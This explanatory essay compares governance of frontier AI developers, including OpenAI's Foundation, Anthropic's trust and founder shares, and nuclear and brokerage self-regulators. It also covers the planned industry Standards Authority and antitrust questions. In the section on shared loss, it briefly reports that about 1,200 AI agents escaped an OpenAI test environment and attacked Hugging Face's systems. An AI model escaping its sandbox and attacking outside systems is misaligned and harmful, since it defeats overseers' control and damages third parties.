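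Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who turn money down. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Even if the directors had thought him the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on public debate as well as the price.

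However, the public cannot make them do so. Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Many investment funds could sue, but a hospital that criminals used the model to attack could not, unless it owned enough stock. A court would also uphold any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made. And unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar, the board and an ordinary majority of the votes can drop the status.

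There is little experience of how listed companies behave under these rules. Boston 25 News gives three examples, all much smaller than Anthropic: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which went public in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. None of them sells anything that could do as much harm as AI developers say their own products could. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the station that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors elected by the shareholders would decide what to do then.

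### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025, after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Gadinis (2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. After the conversion, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. New share sales can reduce the Foundation's percentage, but they do not affect its main power, which is that it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.

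The Foundation is a non-share company with a self-electing board, so OpenAI already uses the form that Tate and Stadler favour. However, the Foundation has no separate membership and sits above a business that has shareholders.

State attorneys general protect charitable assets, and control of the business was such an asset, so OpenAI needed their agreement. Delaware's attorney general published conditions when announcing that the office would not object, and California's signed a memorandum with similar terms. Under these terms, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two.

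The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings but not vote. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

The weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the conversion closed, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was also a director of OpenAI Group. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on both boards. Even then, if the Foundation's board considered dismissing the company's directors, most of its members could be voting on their own dismissal. The Foundation also relies on its shares to pay for its charitable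 work, so a delayed release may cost it money.

Gadinis sums up the conversion as "Mission authority yields to capital." That seems too strong as a description of the legal terms, since the Foundation kept its power over the board and the rule on safety decisions is unusually strict. It may still be right as a prediction of how the directors will behave.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

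Anthropic's mission guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats. In late October, Lichtenberg (2026) listed four trustees and one vacancy in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

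The company intends the trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees may be very good at spotting a chief executive who misleads the board but still need someone else to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which gives it no money and no vote on ordinary matters but lets it elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold four of the board's seven seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust chooses three of these directors by itself but only nominates the fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq would normally require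 independent directors on it. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, and the company has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The founders gained their own formal voting power with the listing. In September The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve this power. A company the seven co-founders jointly own now holds one Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three remaining directors. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share. If they cannot agree, its vote generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders.

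According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, this power would end 450 days after the number of eligible founders had stayed below three for 90 days. The company would then take the share back without payment, and ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. KSL adds that the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover.

The founders are in effect a second guardian. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But while trustees have no financial stake in the company, Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, but a founder who kept the rest would still have about $4 billion that depended on the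 share price.

From the start, Anthropic has also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Until November 2025, one of two routes required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock and some non-voting shares, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The other relied on majorities among the founders and preferred stockholders.

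That threshold no longer applies. In early October 2026, loops examined the company's certificate and found no provision for overriding the trust. It concluded that any such power must come from the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reports that since the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which votes only on a few specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trustees now rests mainly with people who work at Anthropic, many of whom also own ordinary shares.

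| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the guardians | Sitting directors | Sitting trustees |
| Financial stake in the company | About 26% in October 2025 | None |
| Company directors it can choose | All | Three of seven alone, a fourth with consent |
| Can it halt a release directly? | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
| Who can step in if the guardian errs | The attorneys general, for breaches of its legal duties | The founders together with the employees, according to Mowshowitz |

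### When the guardian wants to stop a release

Suppose each company plans to release a new model next week, and its guardian believes the model would help criminals to attack hospitals.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could examine the test results, demand stronger safeguards and, if it was not satisfied, order the company to hold the model back. If the executives ignored the order, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, who could then replace the executives. The attorneys general could also go to court to enforce the conditions. Investors would have no vote on these decisions. They could sue, but they would find it hard to argue that the directors had neglected returns, because the rules forbid directors to consider returns on a safety question.

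Investors without a vote could still push back by refusing to invest in the next funding round, and staff who held shares could threaten to leave. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable shares got him reinstated in five days. The current committee's power is narrower and easier to defend, since it could halt one model without dismissing anyone. But it would face much the same pressure if that model were worth tens of billions of dollars.

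Anthropic's trustees would have to work through other people. They can advise the company, but the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and they cannot dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would probably start by calling the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, are directors whom the trust chose.

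The board would then have to vote to stop the release, which takes four votes if all seven directors attend. Suppose the trust's three directors vote to stop it and the three elected by the founders' share vote to go ahead. The seventh director, whose appointment needed the consent of both sides, decides. If that seat is empty, the vote is three to three and the motion fails. A vacancy could easily happen, since one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

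If the trust's three directors sided with management instead, the trustees could remove them and appoint others. That might take weeks, and the model would go on sale in the meantime. If the trustees won, the founders and employees could try to overrule them. Public shareholders could sell their shares or sue, but Anthropic tells them in the filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, mostly without votes, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic would face further pressure because it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and much of this will fall due whether or not the model goes on sale.

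Anthropic chose this weaker check partly to reassure its investors. After Altman's dismissal, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that even with its full powers, the trust could not remove the chief executive or any employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was still possible. She was probably right, since directors can dismiss a chief executive and the trust helps to choose the directors. Limits on the trust that reassure investors also leave the trustees less able to act against a release they consider dangerous.

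### Fried and Reiter's objection

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) of Harvard Law School argue that both companies have made a serious mistake. They say each company raises billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up. They consider the resulting tension deep and possibly unmanageable. They object that the guardians can hurt investors, and also that guardians who answer to nobody may serve the mission badly.

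Fried and Reiter find only one earlier case of self-appointed guardians with power to override investors, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose members would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. In the abstract published by LexBlog, Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble", saying the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

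A dispute at Ben & Jerry's, then owned by Unilever, shows how a mission guardian can cost shareholders money and still lose influence. In 2021 the ice cream maker's independent board decided to stop sales in the territories that Israel occupies. Several US states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever, so its shareholders bore some of the cost. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling ice cream in those territories and left the board with less influence over sales there than before.

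An AI guardian could fail in a similar way. It might block a model for six months over a danger that turned out to be small, and customers might move to a rival with weaker safeguards. Investors would lose money and the public would be less safe, but the trustees would keep their seats and lose no money. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of the paper, identifies this lack of accountability as the central problem with fully insulated guardians.

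The risk is real, but Ben & Jerry's alone is weak evidence of how often guardians fail. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism. If that is true, the guardian failed partly because it was responsible for the mission but could not protect the person carrying it out. This suggests giving guardians more power over executives, which worried investors are unlikely to want. Fried and Reiter's count leaves out the Danish foundations that Hwang and Lund discuss, presumably because a foundation with a controlling stake loses money along with the other shareholders. OpenAI's Foundation is partly in that position because it holds about a quarter of the shares, but Anthropic's trust is not.

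### Does the objection also apply without shareholders?

Half of Fried and Reiter's objection does not apply to a company without shares. Nobody has bought shares in the hope of a profit that the board could take away, and lenders are owed only what their contracts specify. The staff also own no shares that would gain value if they forced the board to back down, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

The other half applies at least as strongly if the board elects itself, because such a board can misunderstand its purpose for years and no one has the right to remove it. Anthropic's public shareholders have few votes that matter, but they read its accounts, complain to newspapers and sell when they are unhappy, and a falling share price is hard to ignore. A developer that lived on fees and chose its own directors would lack even that signal. Replacing Anthropic's shareholders with a self-electing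 board would therefore make the guardians less accountable, and it would remove the risk they pose to investors only because there would no longer be any investors.

A board that answers to members does better, since groups like the airlines and unions at NAV CANADA can replace directors who misunderstand the company's purpose. But members also have their own interests, and they might remove a director for rightly delaying a profitable model.

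Defenders of guardians argue, with good reason, that investors knew what they were buying. Anthropic warned in its filing that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests in the short, medium or long term, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78, and the shares opened at $111.50. However, the high price may also mean that investors expect the guardians never to make a decision that costs them much money.

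The guardians can reply that accountability to shareholders would defeat their purpose, which is to protect the mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that companies often pay directors in shares, which ties the directors' interests to those of the stockholders who elect them. If stockholders could also dismiss the trustees for blocking a profitable release, the trustees would protect the public only when doing so cost shareholders nothing. Most people at risk from an unsafe model own no shares in the company, so the share price is a poor measure of whether the trustees judged the danger correctly.

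This reply is persuasive against letting shareholders dismiss trustees, but it does not justify letting trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees do face some checks, since their terms are short and the trust agreement lets the company and long-term holders of large stakes sue them if they break its rules. But the company, its large stockholders, its founders and its employees all have a financial interest in the next release. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's Foundation have no such interest, so they are better placed to judge a guardian's conduct. They can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their legal duties, but the directors could meet those duties and still be wrong about whether a model is safe.

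## The case for evaluation bodies run by their member companies

Few attorneys general or trustees could tell by themselves whether a new model would help someone make a weapon, because that takes computers, secret test questions and people who know how models fail. A third view is that developers could keep their shareholders and jointly create an evaluation body to set tests for the whole industry and perhaps carry them out. The body would be a company without shares, with the developers as its members.

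Developers would save money by sharing tests. Suppose a good test of whether models can help with biological attacks costs $20 million a year to build and keep up to date. Five developers working separately would spend $100 million a year on five tests whose results nobody could compare. If they shared one test, each would spend $4 million a year, and a government could see which model had done worst.

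Developers might also give a body access to unreleased models if they had helped write its confidentiality rules, even if they would refuse an outside evaluator. Many of the people best at drawing out a model's hidden abilities already work for developers, which could lend them to the body. A few companies can set up such a body by contract faster than a legislature can create one by law.

Confidentiality and borrowed experts also create risks, because confidentiality can hide a bad result and the experts return to the companies they examined. Evaluators have already objected, in an open letter, to evaluation bodies governed by the companies being tested. But two American industries have policed themselves for decades despite such risks, and the current AI proposal is modeled on one of them.

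### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in every American reactor. A presidential commission urged the electricity companies to set their own standards of excellence and check that each plant met them. By the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit corporation in Atlanta.

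INPO's members are the companies that run US nuclear plants, and their dues pay for its work. Its directors are mostly senior executives of those companies, so the people responsible for the plants also govern their inspector. A council of outsiders advises the board.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team combines permanent INPO staff with "peers", experienced operators and engineers on loan from other plants. They watch the control room crew, follow maintenance jobs, interview plant staff and compare what they find with INPO's standards. The team then reports to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

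The public does not see INPO's ratings, but the industry's chief executives do, at a private annual meeting where a low grade is embarrassing. A low grade also costs a utility money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets their premiums.

The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the industry's growing belief after 1979 that another serious accident at the worst plant could close the best ones. Rees argues that this belief gave every utility a reason to care how the others behaved. INPO's early leaders, many of them from the US Navy's nuclear programme, used this shared interest to develop detailed standards and a common sense of professional duty.

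Rees also showed how much INPO's influence over companies depended on the government. For years INPO had warned managers at the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor discipline at their Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the company's directors, blaming its senior management, and the company's chief executive and its president both soon left.

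AI developers would probably be keenest to copy this arrangement's secrecy. Operators talk more freely about mistakes if newspapers won't report them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, which a campaign group had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. People living near a plant therefore cannot use its rating to press for improvements and have to rely on its competitors, insurer and regulator to do so.

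US nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO began its work. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s, the average was below one. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000.

INPO probably contributed to this, but nobody can say how much, because no American operator stayed outside it as a comparison. The regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants learned from experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) attributed a rise of about 10% in reactors' operating performance to deregulation and to companies that bought up several plants. INPO also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the regulator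 had inspected the plant for years.

Peer evaluation would be harder for an AI body because its members compete with each other. In the 1980s most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Ohio could study a plant in Georgia without helping their employer win its customers. But if a Google engineer spent two weeks with OpenAI's unreleased model, Google might learn how to build a better one. An AI body would have to rely on permanent staff, or make borrowed experts wait before returning to competing work. Either way, it would lose some of the expertise that makes industry evaluation attractive.

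### How brokers police themselves under a federal regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange merged with an older dealers' association. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that sets and enforces rules for its members and is run wholly or partly by their industry. Like INPO, it has no shareholders, but it works much more like a public authority than INPO does. It writes rules, licenses brokers, examines firms, and can fine or expel them from the business.

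FINRA's board has industry governors, who work in the securities business or have close ties to it, and public governors, who do not. The by-laws require more public governors than industry ones. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms choose three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, so the largest banks can't fill all seven seats. The board appoints the public governors, much as NAV CANADA's board fills its independent seats. As a result, neither the member firms nor the investors FINRA exists to protect control the board by their votes.

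FINRA membership is compulsory in practice, because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. These firms cannot leave to avoid an examiner they dislike and continue that business.

Most of FINRA's money comes from fees based on firms' revenue, staff and trading. Fines usually bring in much less, and FINRA's policy is to ignore them when setting pay and to spend them on purposes such as one-off projects and investor education. Without such a rule, examiners might have reason to look for violations that carry large fines. Compulsory fees also protect examiners, because an angry member cannot withhold payment.

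In American law, a private body with as much power over an industry as FINRA has must be supervised by a public body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision.

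Even with all this power, FINRA has a mixed record. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used its public database to study misconduct by financial advisers. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. The study shows that compulsory membership and published discipline can leave a good deal of misconduct in place. It doesn't show that a government agency would have done better, and it could hardly have been done without FINRA's records.

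### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for an American standards body for frontier AI. He had spent months preparing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), and decided to release it after Anthropic's Mythos model showed advanced cyberattack abilities, which he called a "warning shot". He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

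Demis Hassabis's proposed body would have a federal overseer, as FINRA does. It would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on risks to national security. Developers of frontier models, identified by their benchmark scores, would at first share each new model voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that the body would encourage frontier developers to vet key staff, secure their systems and fund safety research properly. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

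Independent technical experts would run the body, and industry would provide most of its funding. Hassabis argued that it needed enough money to hire world-class staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. He also told the Los Angeles Times that the approach "could be ratcheted up" if necessary, to the point of coordinating a slowdown among the leading laboratories. The idea of a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond testing, later caused most of the legal trouble.

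The proposal quickly found support. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it, and Sam Altman called it thoughtful. But Dario Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). Within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations).

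The federal version then stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised President Trump against the idea. The White House had drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had by then begun to discuss a body of their own. *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, in The Information, reports that those talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for the industry to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

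On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In a fuller account of the same reporting for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李 writes that the White House told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

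SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, is already responsible for some of that work, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

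If SAFA only certified auditors, each developer could choose and pay its own, and SAFA would have to catch the lenient ones. If it ran the tests, it would need computing power, secret questions and access to unreleased models, and its staff would see for themselves how a model behaved. Only certifying auditors would be much cheaper and quicker to start, but it would give up most of the advantages of sharing.

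In October a news aggregator reported that SAFA had formally launched, but the report is weak evidence without confirmation from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. As of early December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan, and the companies' own target date had not yet passed. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, was still promoting common rules in December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls him the most notable technology figure behind voluntary principles launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Those principles are separate from SAFA and are not meant to shape future regulation.

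### Who would choose the directors

AI companies already belong to two joint bodies that show how differently SAFA's board could turn out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and develop good practice for frontier safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's board consists of representatives of its member companies, so in effect each large developer has its own director, with none for customers, staff or the public.

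MLCommons has a much wider membership of chipmakers, cloud companies, software firms, universities and others. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Its directors have come from universities as well as companies, but who elected them can't be inferred from where they work. A professor nominated by a company may feel more obliged to that company than one chosen by other academics.

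MLCommons has also shown that rival companies can agree on a safety test. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, uses about 24,000 prompts, half of them kept hidden, to check whether a chatbot gives harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime. But testing a chatbot's answers to single questions is much easier than finding out what an unreleased model would do with weeks of time and access to other computers.

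SAFA's founders considered who would lead it before they settled who would vote. 李 names possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. The candidates would bring authority and, in some cases, deep technical knowledge, but Christiano would advise on standards for a company that the foundation controls.

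The rules for membership were still undecided in September, so it was unclear who would elect the board. If the three founders were the only members and each had one vote, any two could remove a director who insisted on a test that their next models would fail. FINRA's arrangement would be safer, since most of its governors come from outside the industry. But FINRA's public governors can rely on the SEC if the member firms turn against them, while SAFA's outside directors would have no comparable agency to support them. If the founders stopped paying, little of SAFA would remain.

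### Which of the older conditions hold for AI

Nuclear operators and brokers found it difficult to ignore their industry's own inspector because they could not easily leave its membership, someone other than the inspector could punish them, and each member stood to lose if another failed.

AI developers do not have to join an evaluation body. The law never required utilities to join INPO either, but every nuclear operator did, and their insurer made leaving expensive. FINRA's members have to join by law. Hassabis wanted a similar legal requirement for frontier models eventually, but only a government can keep an untested model out of the American market, and the companies' September plan did not involve one. 李 reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers might come under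 SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough, but they could still refuse.

Two other voluntary agreements suggest how uneven membership could be. Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits in the White House accord of 29 September. The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. Ten AI companies signed it, promising to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

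| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Standards Authority | Founder | Founder | Founder | Not expected in the first assessments |
| White House accord | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris call | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three. The US and Chinese governments also did not join the Paris call. A developer that finds one set of promises inconvenient can still sign another and describe itself as responsible.

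The second condition, that someone is able to punish, is only partly met. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor and the SEC can put a broker out of business, but no federal agency licenses AI models in this way. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the White House accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but there is no penalty attached to missing them.

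The government can hurt an AI company in several ways. In 2026 the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases under pressure from the administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading developers. If a company falsely advertised that it met SAFA's standards, the FTC could probably treat that as deception. States are also acting. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits from 2028, as Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explains. But these powers are not tied to an evaluation body's findings. At Peach Bottom the inspector and the regulator were dealing with the same failings at the same plant, whereas no agency has to act on a bad report from SAFA.

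Insurance could help tie a developer's costs to its evaluation results. If a developer had to carry insurance against harm to outsiders, and the insurer charged more after a poor evaluation, the developer would pay for its weaknesses before any accident happened. But AI has no counterpart to the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which covers most of that industry and can draw on decades of ratings. Insurers would also struggle to price a policy against something that has never happened, such as a model disabling a hospital network.

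Shared loss is the hardest condition to judge. In the nuclear industry, federal law imposes part of the shared loss. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every American reactor must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Brokers likewise pay into a fund that protects customers when a brokerage fails. Companies bear these costs in addition to the damage to their industry's reputation.

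When one AI developer has an accident, the others share some of the reputational damage. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the incident as a wake-up call for the industry. The incident was one of the main reasons Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown, even though the agents were OpenAI's. The FTC's investigation covers several companies. After a worse accident, lawmakers might well restrict every frontier developer, including the careful ones.

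However, an accident at one developer can help its rivals, since customers can change developers far more easily than a town can replace a badly run nuclear plant. Investors also seem to expect one developer's accident to do little harm to the others, as they bought Anthropic's shares eagerly only four months after the Hugging Face attack.

Developers could give themselves a reason to want strict evaluation by insuring one another. If ten of them agreed to split the cost of harm to outsiders equally, an accident costing $600 million would cost each of them $60 million. Each would then want a strict evaluator, at least for the other nine. Few developers would sign such an agreement without first seeing how the others tested their models, so the insurance and the evaluation body would probably have to develop together.

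So AI lacks the first condition and meets the other two only weakly. This is a serious problem if SAFA is meant to restrain developers against their will. It matters less if SAFA only writes tests for willing developers to use, since MLCommons does something similar without compelling anyone.

### The antitrust problem

Rivals who meet to set safety standards can also use the meeting to limit competition. The main American law against this, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five developers agree on a test for cyberattack skills and each then decides for itself whether to release its model, the agreement is probably lawful. If all five promise to hold their next models back until 2028, they have agreed to limit what they sell, and customers will have to make do with older models. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see agreements to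 slow AI development as limits of this kind.

A safety purpose does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price, on the ground that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition should govern such markets.

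The standards themselves can also shut rivals out. In the early 1980s the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring faced a cheaper plastic product. The private association that wrote the national electrical code was about to vote on approving it. Anyone could join the association, so steel interests recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting, and the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company that led the effort was not immune from an antitrust suit. The steel industry had in effect bought the vote through memberships, even though the association had no shares to sell.

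In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He thinks the dispute is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that SAFA would make it harder for developers of open models to compete. If SAFA required every frontier developer to employ fifty security staff, OpenAI would barely notice the cost, but a company with two hundred employees might leave the market. SAFA could reduce this risk by requiring a level of security and letting each developer decide how to reach it.

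The companies reply that competition is part of the safety problem, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public then gets the dangerous model anyway. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

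According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the request for an antitrust exemption by saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, the current head of the department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating on 17 November whether existing law was enough.

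Kanter is probably right about a body that only tests models. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and much of what SAFA plans to do is similar. Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it and continue to make their own decisions. SAFA could therefore publish a test and a result while letting each developer decide when to release its models. The 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models.

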